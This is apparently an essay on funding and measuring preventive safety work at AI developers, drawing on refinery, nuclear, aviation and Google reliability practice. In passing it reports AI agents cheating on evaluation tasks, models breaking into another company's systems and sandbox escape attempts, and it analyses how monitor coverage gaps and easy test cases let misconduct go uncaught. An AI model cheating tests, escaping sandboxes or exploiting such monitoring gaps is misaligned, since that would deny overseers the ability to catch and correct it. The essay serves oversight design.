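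Banks that scored higher before the 2008 financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, a lower risk of extreme losses, and better profits and stock returns. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year also predicted a lower risk of extreme losses and higher profits the next year.

This is better evidence than anything from Microsoft, BP or Boeing, because it compares many companies and includes a real disaster. The main doubt is about cause, since a cautious bank may choose both to pay its risk officer well and to make safer loans. In that case, raising the officer's pay at a reckless bank would achieve little. The index also combines pay with formal authority, so it can't show the effect of pay alone. And banks could judge a risk officer's warnings against loan records, whereas an AI developer may have little experience of the risk in question.

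Still, an AI developer could easily repeat the comparison. Its board could ask how the pay and rank of its heads of safety and security compare with those of its head of product, and ask the same about the engineers two or three levels below them.

### What AI developers disclose

Outsiders can see some executive pay but almost nothing about engineers' promotions. US companies with listed shares have to explain how they pay their top executives, which is why Microsoft's security bonus is public. Anthropic came under similar rules when it filed to sell shares to the public in 2026. The details to look for in such a filing are how much of a bonus depends on safety, who judges the result, and whether the company can take the money back after an incident. The rules don't require companies to publish their promotion criteria, and they usually cover the pay of only a handful of people, who may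 not include the head of safety.

Equity makes up much of the pay at AI developers, but it gives each employee only a weak incentive to prevent a disaster. An engineer with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 if an incident cut the company's value by 5%. If a year of careful upkeep lowers the chance of that incident by one percentage point, it reduces her expected loss by $1,500. A promotion might be worth $100,000 a year. Her shares give her a similarly weak incentive to ship features, so the prospect of promotion will usually decide which of the two she does.

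Equity can also discourage warnings. In May 2024, the public learned that OpenAI's exit documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of former employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's equity this way, and it dropped the terms. An employee who had read the terms would still have had good reason to hesitate before raising a safety problem in public.

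### A promotion case for a monitoring engineer

In this invented case, an engineer has spent a year maintaining the software that monitors an AI developer's internal agents. Her manager has put her up for promotion. The promotion committee knows little about monitoring, so the manager backs each claim with evidence the committee can check for itself.

| Claim | Evidence the committee can check |
|---|---|
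| The monitor now covers 96% of agent sessions, up from 71% | The finance team's list of computing jobs, matched against the monitor's log |
| 37 of 40 staged violations reached a responder within 30 minutes, up from 22 of 40 | Results kept by the security team, which chose the violations and did not warn her |
| False alarms fell from 60 a day to 25 | The same staged violations, rerun after the change, and a sample of dismissed sessions |
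| She reported a gap in her own monitor the day she found it | The dates of the report and the repair |
| A colleague ran the monitor for three weeks without her | The colleague's account and the alert log for those weeks |
| Training systems can no longer start until they send data to the monitor | The launch checklist, and two launches that waited because of it |

The staged violations are the best evidence that the monitor improved. If nothing had changed, a jump from 22 to 37 would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The security team could run 40 tests in a few weeks, whereas the manager in the earlier example needed four and a half years of incident records. The result covers only the kinds of misconduct the team thought to stage, so the team should keep inventing new kinds. Otherwise the engineer could tune the monitor to the test.

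Some committee members may object that she was only doing her job. That is fair for the first three claims, for which a good rating and a bonus might be the right reward. But to get the rule about new training systems, she had to see that coverage would keep slipping, persuade other teams to accept a delay, and make the fix work without her. Most companies would call this senior engineering if the result were a product.

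Reporting the gap should count in her favour, even though it was in her own monitor. If the committee marks her down for it, the other monitoring engineers will hear about it before the next round. The committee should also ignore the company's lack of serious incidents that year. If there had been one, it should have been ready to promote her on the same evidence.

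## Measuring prevention before accidents happen

On 17 March 2005, the manager of BP's oil refinery in Texas City, Texas, told his supervisors that the year's safety performance so far "may be the best ever". Six days later an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. BP judged the refinery's safety mainly by its rate of personal injuries, which was very low.

### What the injury rate missed at Texas City

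The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how operators restarting a unit after maintenance pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for over three hours without letting any out. The tower's level gauge covered only a five-foot span near the bottom. Sixteen minutes before the explosion, it indicated about 8 feet of liquid when the tower held 158. The liquid overflowed, gushed from a vent stack and formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. Everyone who died was working in or near trailers that BP had placed close to the stack.

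BP's injury rate had a similar fault. It covered hazards such as falls, which usually hurt one person at a time, but showed almost nothing about process safety (keeping dangerous materials inside tanks and pipes).

Process safety was getting worse by other measures. Leaks and other releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. At the end of 2004 the refinery had completed only 33% of the follow-up actions from its incident investigations. Its completion rate for all process safety tasks had fallen from 95% to 79% in two years. The refinery's process safety manager said the rate had dropped since BP took it out of the bonus formula in 2003. He may have been right that people stopped doing the work, but the Board also found a habit of ticking off tasks that nobody had done, so the earlier 95% may have included tasks that were never done.

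The refinery's business plan for 2005 warned that the site would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". BP's executives had considered stepping in but decided against it because the injury rate had improved.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker, concluded that injury rates had given BP "a false sense of confidence". The panel also found that BP combined figures from different refineries as they moved up the company, so formal reports to senior managers no longer showed how each refinery was doing. BP had tracked some useful process safety figures but apparently didn't understand or accept what they meant. Texas City therefore needed more people who would act on bad results, as well as better measures.

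Warning signs in the figures are easier to identify after an explosion. Baker's panel found serious process safety weaknesses at all five of BP's US refineries, but only one had a disaster on this scale. Measures of this kind can show that a site is in danger, but not whether or when an accident will happen. The professional body IChemE makes the same point in its guidance for chemical engineers.

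### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, and a leading indicator measures the state of safeguards before any accident. In *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), advises companies to choose one lagging indicator and at most two leading ones for each important safeguard. At a chemical storage site, the lagging indicator for maintenance might be the number of leaks from failed hoses, pumps and valves, and the leading indicator might be the percentage of critical equipment that staff inspected on schedule. HSE counts a leak as harm even if it hurt nobody, which gives managers more events to learn from than an injury rate would.

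Each leading indicator also needs a tolerance, the amount it may fall short of its target before managers intervene. HSE wants the management team to set the tolerance, not the person who does the work.

The paired indicators are most useful when they disagree. If inspections are on time but hoses keep leaking, HSE concludes that the inspections probably don't work. If inspections are late and nothing leaks, it concludes that the company is probably measuring the wrong activity. The second conclusion is risky where leaks are rare, because a site in the grace period of a capability trap, when skipped work has not yet caused failures, would show the same pattern. A manager should rule this out before dropping the indicator.

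After Texas City, the US Chemical Safety Board asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association, and the United Steelworkers union to write a standard for such measures. API's *Recommended Practice 754*, first published in 2010, sorts them into four tiers. Keim, testifying for API, described the top two tiers as releases of greater and lesser consequence. The examples in the last column are suggestions for AI developers.

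| Tier | At a refinery | At an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A release with serious consequences | A model breaks into another company's systems |
| 2 | A release with lesser consequences | A model reaches the internet without permission but harms nobody |
| 3 | A challenge to a safety system, such as pressure above the safe limit | A sandbox blocks a model's attempt to escape |
| 4 | A measure of working discipline, such as inspections done on time | The share of monitor tests that staff ran on schedule |

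API collects national figures for Tiers 1 and 2. Refineries use Tiers 3 and 4 internally.

The standard may have helped, but the national figures can't show how much. API reports that the five-year average rate of Tier 1 events fell by 33% between 2012 and 2025, and the Tier 2 rate by 34%, although both have levelled off in recent years. But the "five-year" average for 2012 includes only 2011 and 2012, because API had no earlier data, and 2011 was by far the worst year for Tier 1. Comparing 2012–2016 with 2021–2025 gives a fall of 13% for Tier 1 and 21% for Tier 2. More refineries also joined over the period, and there is no comparison group of refineries that went without the indicators.

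API warns against comparing one year's count with the next, even for the whole industry, and a single refinery's count is far less informative. In 2025, 92 refineries reported 77 Tier 1 events. If events occur at random, a refinery with the average rate has a 43% chance of having none in a year, and a refinery with twice that rate still has a 19% chance.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendations Status Change Summary* (2012) made this criticism and noted that the drafting committee included no statisticians. It also objected that each refinery can define Tiers 3 and 4 in its own way, so nobody can compare them across refineries, and that the standard did too little to protect people who report near misses. The steelworkers' union had left the committee in 2009 because management had too many of the votes. In 2022 the Board accepted a revised standard as an alternative to what it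 had asked for, although its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* from that year still says too few kinds of people took part.

### Checking whether maintenance works

Operators can complete all their scheduled maintenance and still have unreliable equipment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) addressed this problem in its maintenance rule, issued in 1991 and in effect since 1996. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Nuclear Maintenance Rule*, the rule requires operators to monitor whether their maintenance is effective, but it didn't require new maintenance methods or change how often they had to do preventive work. NRC's *Final Supporting Statement for Requirement for Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance* explains that safety equipment must remain able to perform its function, and that the rule also covers some other equipment whose failure could shut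 down a reactor or set off safety systems.

Suppose a plant services a backup pump every month as planned, but the pump fails to start in one test out of five. The plant would get full marks on a measure of whether it followed the schedule, but under the maintenance rule it would have to explain the failures.

Maintenance can also create danger, because a cooling pump can't run while it is being repaired. In 1998, NRC staff proposed requiring operators to assess the effect on safety before taking equipment out of service (Callan, 1998). An AI developer that switches off a monitor to upgrade it faces the same problem, and could pause its riskiest runs until the monitor is back on.

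NRC's *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1995) justifies the maintenance rule by citing a clear link between effective maintenance and safety. The rule's own effect is harder to measure. The average US reactor produced about two-thirds of its maximum output in 1990 and almost nine-tenths in 2000, which suggests fewer breakdowns. But some of that gain came before the rule took effect in 1996, and electricity markets were also giving owners new reasons to keep plants running.

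### Learning from near misses in aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody warned TWA's.

The US government responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and others report near misses and mistakes in confidence. NASA removes their names and passes on the lessons, and it has no power to punish anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration can penalize pilots, but it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within 10 days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

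People have filed more than two million reports, which shows that they trust the system but not how many accidents it has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but airlines also introduced better training and alarms that warn pilots of high ground over the same period, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can rise either because flying has become more dangerous or because people trust the system more.

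Staff at the Texas City refinery lacked that trust. In the five years before the explosion, liquid rose above the gauge's range in more than three-quarters of the tower's start-ups, and operators reported none of these events as a safety problem. Managers could have found them in the computer records but never looked. The refinery's own business plan said that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

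In July 2026, OpenAI had the same problem within one company that United and TWA had between them. The people who restarted the evaluations did not know about the agents' message board, though other staff did. A small team that takes reports in confidence, plays no part in performance reviews and sends a weekly summary to everyone who can restart a run would have made this less likely.

### Five measures for an AI developer

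The table adapts these ideas to monitoring, evaluation upkeep and incident prevention. An agent-hour is one AI agent working for one hour. A planted case is a staged violation.

| Measure | Formula | How to improve the figure without improving safety | What counters this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring coverage | Monitored agent-hours ÷ all agent-hours | Run more harmless agents under the monitor | Report each type of work separately |
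| Detection rate | Planted cases caught ÷ planted cases run | Plant easy cases | Let another team choose the cases |
| Time from alert to decision | Alerts decided within 30 minutes ÷ all alerts | Close alerts unread | Check how reviewers handle planted cases |
| Evaluations revalidated on schedule | Evaluations revalidated by their due date ÷ evaluations due | Tick them off without checking | Put known faults in a few evaluations |
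| Overdue incident actions | Actions still open after their due date ÷ all actions that have fallen due | Move the date, or close the action after a superficial fix | Keep the original date, and try to repeat the incident |

The time measure uses the share of alerts decided within a limit because an average can hide the worst cases. An average would leave out an alert that nobody ever decides, since it has no decision time, but the formula above counts it as a failure.

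HSE's advice to pair indicators applies here too. For example, labs could track how many evaluations are revalidated on schedule alongside how many faults users find in evaluations that have just passed revalidation. If both figures are high, the checks are happening on time but missing faults.

### How much misconduct would a monitor catch?

Suppose testers plant 60 cases and a monitor catches 51 of them, or 85%. With so few cases, the true rate is uncertain, and a standard method (the Wilson interval) gives a 95% range of roughly 74% to 92%. Halving the width of that range would take about four times as many cases.

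The monitor covers only 70% of the company's agent-hours. If c is coverage and d is the detection rate, the share of all comparable events it would catch is

c × d = 0.70 × 0.85 = 0.595

or about 60%. "Comparable" means events that resemble the planted cases.

If the company can afford only one improvement, it could raise coverage from 70% to 95%, which gives 0.95 × 0.85, or about 81%. Or it could raise detection from 85% to 95%, which gives 0.70 × 0.95, or about 67%. Raising coverage looks much better, though it may also cost more. A company that reported only its 85% detection rate would not notice that it had this choice.

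This calculation assumes that an hour of unmonitored work is no riskier than an hour of monitored work. If it is k times as risky, the share caught becomes

cd / [c + k(1 − c)]

The table shows how the result changes, assuming that any work still unmonitored keeps the same relative risk.

| Risk of unmonitored work | Now | Coverage raised to 95% | Detection raised to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-third of the risk of monitored work | 74% | 84% | 83% |
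| The same | 60% | 81% | 67% |
| Three times the risk | 37% | 73% | 42% |

If the company has put its monitors on the riskiest work, as it should, improving detection helps about as much as expanding coverage. If it has misjudged which work is risky, the monitors catch little more than a third of events, and improving detection hardly helps. OpenAI misjudged the risk this way when it left ExploitGym unmonitored.

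An alert also has to lead to a decision. If responders decide what to do about only 80% of genuine alerts in time, the company stops about 48% of events, not 60%, even under the original assumption.

Managers need to allow for chance when they set a tolerance. Suppose they order a review whenever the detection rate on 60 monthly cases falls below 80%. A monitor whose true rate is still 85% would trigger a review about one month in nine. That is acceptable if the review takes a day, but perhaps not if a low score also stops releases, in which case managers could run another 60 cases before stopping them.

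### How people game safety measures

Anyone whose bonus or reputation depends on these figures can improve them with little effort. This can happen without dishonesty, since a busy team will naturally start with whatever is easiest to cover or test.

A company can easily inflate its coverage, the share of agent hours it monitors. If it monitors 700 of 1,000 hours, it could run harmless agents under the monitor for another 1,000 hours and raise its coverage from 70% to 85%, with the same 300 hours still unmonitored. Separate figures for coding, training and evaluations would expose this. The total number of agent hours should come from computing bills.

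Easy test cases can also inflate the detection rate. Suppose 40 of the 60 planted cases are easy and the monitor catches 38 of them, while it catches 13 of the 20 hard ones. If the testers replace ten hard cases with easy ones, they should expect the monitor to catch about 54 of the 60, which would raise the detection rate from 85% to 90% even though the monitor hasn't improved. A separate team should therefore choose the cases, add new ones regularly, keep some the same from month to month for comparison, and report the easy and hard results separately.

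A reviewer can meet a 30-minute target by closing every alert after a few seconds. Planted cases reveal this too, provided they reach the reviewer and count as caught only if she recognises them. She shouldn't know which alerts are planted. If she wrongly dismisses one, the company should first check how many alerts she had that day, since penalising her would teach reviewers to escalate everything.

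Ticking off checks that nobody has done may be the hardest habit to stop, because the paperwork looks the same whether or not anyone did them. At Texas City, staff had ticked off the safety analysis for the trailers near the vent stack although nobody had properly analysed the hazard, and had marked an outdated start-up procedure as current. An AI developer could test for this habit by deliberately breaking the grader in an evaluation due for revalidation, after warning the people who rely on its scores. If the evaluation passes revalidation, someone has signed it off without running it properly.

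Near-miss reports can be gamed in a different way. If managers reward low numbers, staff keep quiet, but if each team has to file two reports a month, many reports will be about trivial problems, such as spelling mistakes in alert messages. It is better to set no target for the number of reports and to track how many led to a repair. A developer can also search its sandbox logs for blocked escape attempts and calculate what share of them staff reported. Because an AI agent's logs can record most of what it tried, an AI developer has a better chance than most companies of learning how much its staff leave out. A refinery's computers, for example, record liquid levels but often not what people nearly did wrong.

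### What developers publish

No AI developer appears to publish all five figures, or even one of them in a form that outsiders could track from quarter to quarter.

Anthropic's figure for how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks is the closest thing to a detection rate, but it doesn't cover whether a human reviewer saw them. OpenAI has published its 30-minute target for notifying staff and its rule on which work must be monitored, but not how often it meets the target or what share of agent-hours its monitors cover.

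Developers have published one-off audits of evaluations, such as OpenAI's review of SWE-Bench Pro, but they don't regularly report how many of their own evaluations are due for checking. Anthropic's public log of safety goals comes closest to a record of overdue actions, because outsiders can see when the company finished some of the goals. OpenAI has described many of the repairs it made after the Hugging Face incident, but outsiders can't calculate how many are late without a list of due dates.

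Some details should stay private. A list of unmonitored systems would help an attacker, and a list of the planted cases that the monitor missed might too. A single percentage for each broad type of work reveals much less.

Developers may also keep quiet because publishing their results could embarrass them. The company in the worked example would have to admit that it expects to miss 40% of comparable misconduct, while a competitor that measures nothing could say it had found no problems. Common definitions would make companies' figures easier to compare. Without them, one company may count a session as monitored when software scans it, and another only when a person could review it. API avoids ranking refineries by publishing totals for the whole industry. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a total would give each of them less anonymity, and it could hide one very poor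 monitor behind several good ones.

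## Protecting money, computing power and staff time

A developer that learns its monitors would miss 40% of comparable misconduct still has to find the money, computing power and engineers to improve them. It allocates these in an annual budget and then in weekly decisions about who gets which chips, and preventive work tends to do badly in both.

### Why a preventive budget loses

Suppose a new monitor would use $10 million of computing power a year and lower the yearly chance of a serious incident from 4% to 2%. An incident would do $2 billion of damage. The developer would bear $400 million of that through repairs, delays and lost customers, and the rest would fall on outsiders, such as a company whose systems a model breaks into. On average, the monitor would prevent $40 million of damage a year, four times its cost. But the developer would save only $8 million of that, so a finance director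 who counts only the developer's own losses would reject the monitor.

If the developer bore $1 billion of the damage, the monitor would save it $20 million a year, but the developer might still choose a training run instead. Chips are scarce, and the training run might return $25 million for the same $10 million. The people who want the training run can also point to better test scores within weeks, while the monitor's two percentage points are an estimate. If the real figure were half a point, the monitor would save only $5 million a year, and several years of incident records wouldn't show the difference.

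The weekly decision is even harder. A week of monitoring costs about $190,000, and skipping it raises the chance of an incident by about 0.04 percentage points. A manager who skips it every week for a year has a 96% chance of no incident, compared with 98% if she runs it every week.

Competition for chips also grows as AI speeds up research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

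(labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

where labour includes the work of both people and AI. If AI doubles the labour, each extra chip adds 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as much progress as before. A chip that runs a monitor now costs the company 46% more in lost research, although the monitor is no more expensive to run. The exponents are only one estimate, but any model in which researchers need chips to test their ideas will point the same way.

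Investors add to the pressure. In *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026), critics of the industry argue that the rewards for speed will always outweigh the push for safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares at valuations in the trillions, and Goldman Sachs expects companies to spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years. But in September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a share sale that year because the company had too much safety work to do.

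### When each developer waits for the others

A developer may also hold back on prevention because it expects its competitors to. In this invented example, two developers each start with a profit of 10. Funding more prevention costs 1, and a developer that does so alone loses another 1 in sales to its faster competitor. A serious incident at either company would bring restrictions and lost customers for both. The expected loss to each is 5 if neither funds more prevention, 4 if only one does, and 0 if both do. The loss falls only slightly when one does because a single careless developer is enough to cause an incident.

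| | B funds more prevention | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| **A funds more prevention** | A earns 9, B earns 9 | A earns 4, B earns 7 |
| **A does not** | A earns 7, B earns 4 | A earns 5, B earns 5 |

If B funds more prevention, A earns 9 by doing the same and 7 by holding back. If B doesn't, A earns 4 by funding more alone and 5 by holding back. Each will therefore fund more prevention only if it expects the other to, and both can end up with 5 although they would prefer 9. Game theorists call this an assurance game.

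With these numbers, A should go ahead with prevention if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that B will too. If A had three competitors, any of which could cause the incident, it would need to be about 69% sure that each one would go ahead. A believable promise is enough to solve this problem. But if a developer could gain more than 3 in sales by skipping prevention, it would do better to skip it whatever the others did. Promises would then fail unless somebody could check and enforce them.

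Public statements by people at the developers mostly fit the assurance game. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling for slower improvement in model capability so that risk prevention would have time to keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

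Anthropic committed on its own only to the first of Amodei's three steps, giving outside evaluators access like an employee's. The other two, common limits among companies in democratic countries and then a global agreement, depend on others. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Amodei had already argued in the essay that there was a limit to this, because Chinese projects would pull ahead if US companies slowed by more than their lead.

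By late October Anthropic's position had not changed. Mowshowitz reads its investor prospectus as confirming that the company will accept the evaluators but won't slow down alone. On 5 November Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported an independent group's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The finding shows how much upkeep has to speed up if development doesn't slow. It doesn't show that Amodei broke a promise, because most of that year came before the essay and he had made the slowdown conditional.

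Competition explains some kinds of neglect better than others. A developer might well hesitate to adopt monitoring that increases a run's computing needs by 20%, although OpenAI did so after July without waiting for its competitors. Competition doesn't explain a failure to correct an on-call rota or delete a shared password, because neither task would make a developer lose its lead.

### What developers have promised and reported

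OpenAI made the best-known promise of safety resources in July 2023. It said that over the next four years it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. *Fortune* reported that month that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and had never given it anything close to 20%. Jan Leike, one of the two leaders, said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

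That happened more than two years ago and doesn't show what OpenAI spends now. But the pledge was worded so that it would have lost most of its value even if OpenAI had kept it. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI's spending on computing power is growing about threefold a year. If its computing power grew that fast, 20% of the 2023 amount would be less than 7% of the total after one year and less than 1% after three. The pledge also set no yearly minimum, so the team could not easily say when the company had fallen behind.

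Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its computing power for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development led by AI used about 12%.

One week is a small sample, and this one began on the day the Hugging Face break-in ended, before developers had responded to it. The percentage covers only research and development, so it probably leaves out monitoring customers. It is also a single total, so it doesn't separate upkeep from experiments that ended in a paper.

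Outsiders also can't reliably convert the July share of 6% into a sum of money. Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 60% of the revenue that Mowshowitz reports for the quarter. Six per cent of $10 billion is $600 million, but if the July share was typical, spending on safety research and development must be well below that, because much of the $10 billion pays for serving customers.

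For OpenAI, the nearest equivalent is the 20% that monitoring adds, which doesn't measure the rest of its safety budget. No AI developer appears to publish its total safety spending in dollars, the number of people who do preventive work, or the share of either that goes to upkeep. Accounting rules don't require a company to separate safety from its other research costs. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a legal duty to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. In principle, that duty covers the outsiders in the monitor example, but it doesn't set a minimum budget.

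More disclosure may follow, as Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing how computing power is divided and having the outside evaluators check the figures. Until other developers publish the same figure, nobody can tell whether 6% is high or low for the industry.

### Google's cap on operational work

Money and chips don't help a team whose engineers spend every day on urgent tickets. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google staff, describes a rule meant to prevent this. Google's site reliability engineers, who keep its large online services running, are supposed to spend at most 50% of their time on operational work, such as answering alerts and handling routine requests, and the rest on engineering that reduces future operational work.

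When a team goes over the cap, Google can send the excess work back to the developers who built the service. Suppose eight engineers work a total of 320 hours a week and operational work takes 200 of those hours. The cap is 160, so the developers have to take 40 hours of tickets or late-night calls, which gives them a good reason to fix whatever is causing those tickets and calls.

The team in the earlier firefighting example needed such a rule. A flaw that added 27 staff-weeks of late work left the team time for only 27% of the next model's preparation, and the team never recovered. If the company had reserved 12 of the cycle's 85 staff-weeks for preparation, it would have released the flawed model four working days late. The team would have completed 40% of the next model's preparation, which is above the tipping point, and would have returned to full preparation within five cycles.

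Google's cap on repetitive operational work seems to have held reasonably well on average. In the company's internal surveys, reliability engineers reported spending about a third of their time on such work. But some reported 80%, so some teams had either ignored the cap or failed to hand back the excess. This evidence comes from Google's own engineers, who had no comparison group of similar teams without a cap.

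At an AI developer, a monitoring team could use the same cap and return excess false alarms to the team whose product causes them. When an alert suggests that a model is misbehaving, the monitoring team should decide whether it is and hand over only the repair, because a product team that wants its training run to continue shouldn't judge its own model.

### Error budgets

Google also limits how unreliable a service may become before its developers have to stop releasing new features. If the target is for a service to work 99.9% of the time, it can fail for 0.1% of a 90-day quarter:

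90 × 24 × 60 × 0.001 = 129.6 minutes

Google calls these 130 minutes the error budget. The developers can use them as they like, for instance by releasing new features quickly and accepting a few failures. Once the minutes run out, all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes stop until the service is reliable enough again. An engineer who wants a freeze only has to show that the budget has run out, not that the next release is dangerous.

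This would suit monitor uptime. A developer could bar new agents from starting if a monitor is down for more than 130 minutes in a quarter, until the team has repaired it. Production staff would then lose something when the monitor failed. The capability trap model suggests that without such a loss, they won't make time to maintain it.

The count has to include systems that should have sent data to the monitor and didn't. When Anthropic's filters were off for its contractors, the monitor could have had perfect uptime on the traffic it received while missing other traffic for almost a year. The length of each outage matters too. One 130-minute outage would be much more dangerous than 130 one-minute outages, because agents taking OpenAI's ExploitGym test needed only four hours to find a way to cheat on any task. For the riskiest runs, it would be better to stop work whenever the monitor stops.

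Error budgets don't suit catastrophic harm. They work for online services because most failures there are frequent, brief and reversible, so a team can use up part of the budget, learn from it and slow down. A developer can't allow itself one catastrophe and freeze releases afterwards. If it set the budget at one catastrophe in a thousand years, it would learn almost nothing from a quarter without a catastrophe about whether it was meeting the target. If the budget counted near misses instead, staff could avoid a freeze by not reporting them.

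### A percentage for upkeep

Building owners often ignore a much simpler rule. In its 1990 report *Committing to the Cost of Ownership*, the US National Research Council advised public agencies to spend 2 to 4% of their buildings' replacement value on maintenance and repair every year. It advised agencies with a backlog to spend more until they had cleared it. The percentage was meant for a large group of buildings over time, since a new office needs little work in its first few years and an old one may suddenly need a new roof.

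The rule has a sensible basis, because upkeep costs depend on how much an organisation owns, not on how much money it has left. But the percentage was only a recommendation, and it clearly hasn't stopped agencies from putting repairs off. The US Government Accountability Office estimates that overdue maintenance on federal property more than doubled between 2017 and 2024, to about $370 billion, although some of that increase comes from inflation in building costs and from better counting.

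An AI developer would need a much larger percentage for its evaluations. In the earlier invented example, an evaluation took 100 hours to build and five hours a month to maintain, so yearly upkeep was 60% of replacement value. AI then cut building time to 10 hours and upkeep to 2.5 hours a month, which raised yearly upkeep to 300%. If the company had fixed the budget at 60%, it would now provide six hours a year for 30 hours of work. A fixed percentage of replacement value becomes too small whenever AI reduces building time proportionally more than maintenance time. It would be safer to set aside hours for each evaluation in use and revise the number once or twice a year using repair records.

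### The disaster money that Congress set aside

A 2018 law also lets the United States government set aside 6% of its estimated spending on certain disaster grants for projects that reduce future damage. The amount grows after a bad year, when politicians would otherwise be most tempted to spend everything on relief. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) distributed the money through the Building Resilient Infrastructure and Communities (BRIC) programme.

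On 4 April 2025 FEMA announced it was ending BRIC and cancelling awards made from 2020 to 2023. It called the programme wasteful and "politicized", according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. CBS News found that the cut affected nearly 700 projects, including a flood control system in a Louisiana town where floods devastated 60% of the buildings in 2016. NOTUS reported that about $3.6 billion was at stake, while Smart Cities Dive reported $4.5 billion.

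Twenty states sued FEMA for cancelling its disaster prevention program. In August a federal judge, Richard Stearns, temporarily stopped FEMA from using the program's money for anything else, and in December he ruled that the cancellation was unlawful. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA's Gutting of Disaster Mitigation Program Ruled Unlawful* reports that he found, among other violations, that FEMA had redirected prevention money to relief after disasters and had refused to provide a minimum amount for prevention each year. The states had cited a study estimating that this kind of spending saves about $6 for every dollar spent.

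FEMA still didn't restart the programme. The states went back to court in February 2026 and on 6 March won an order requiring FEMA to act promptly, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Campbell Secures Court Order Requiring Trump Administration To Restore Billions* (2026). Stearns accepted that layoffs, a budget freeze and a change of leadership had contributed to the delay. Later that month FEMA offered up to $1 billion in new grants. Bloomberg Government's *FEMA to Offer $1 Billion for Disaster Resilience After Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the offer to the court's order.

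The states had a law they could enforce, while OpenAI's safety team had nothing to enforce in 2024. But communities still lost almost a year, and an AI developer may replace its best model several times in that time. The layoffs also show that protecting a budget isn't enough if the organisation can remove the people who spend it. DuPont's maintenance programme lost staff in much the same way while it was saving the company money.

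Even before BRIC was cancelled, critics complained that rural and poorer communities struggled with its complicated applications and the requirement to pay part of the cost (CT Mirror, 2025). A protected safety budget could have a similar problem. Researchers are used to writing proposals and would probably win most of the money, while an engineer who wants to retire an old password system might never apply.

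### Fixed shares of computing power

A developer could protect a share of its chips instead, and some economic modelling supports this. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among customers, safety research and capability research. The simulations tested rules that keep each share constant. The developer lost little by committing to the shares before anyone knew how productive safety research would be, unless that research also improved model capability.

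Gan also compares taking the extra chips only from customers with taking some from research on AI capabilities as well. In the main version of the model, taking them only from customers, with larger cuts early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule tested that also takes chips from capabilities research. Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces danger, so these percentages depend on assumptions, and the comparison between rules is more informative than the size of the reductions.

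Gan's exception matters for preventive work because repairing a training environment usually makes an AI model both safer and more useful. Gan's model assumes that safety research is a single activity that always adds knowledge, so it can't show what happens when a company uses the chips it reserved for safety on the wrong project.

Companies would also have an incentive to label capability work as safety work, which would defeat a limit on capability work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, therefore propose counting doubtful cases as capability work. That is reasonable for slowing AI down, but it could hurt maintenance. If a company had to count environment repairs towards a capped total, its reviewers would compete for chips with the researchers whose environments they were fixing. Westover and Sheffield also ignore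 activities that need little computing power because these hardly affect the pace, but many of the most useful preventive chores need almost none. A developer could meet a 6% safety target with one large experiment and still be sending alerts to someone who had changed teams.

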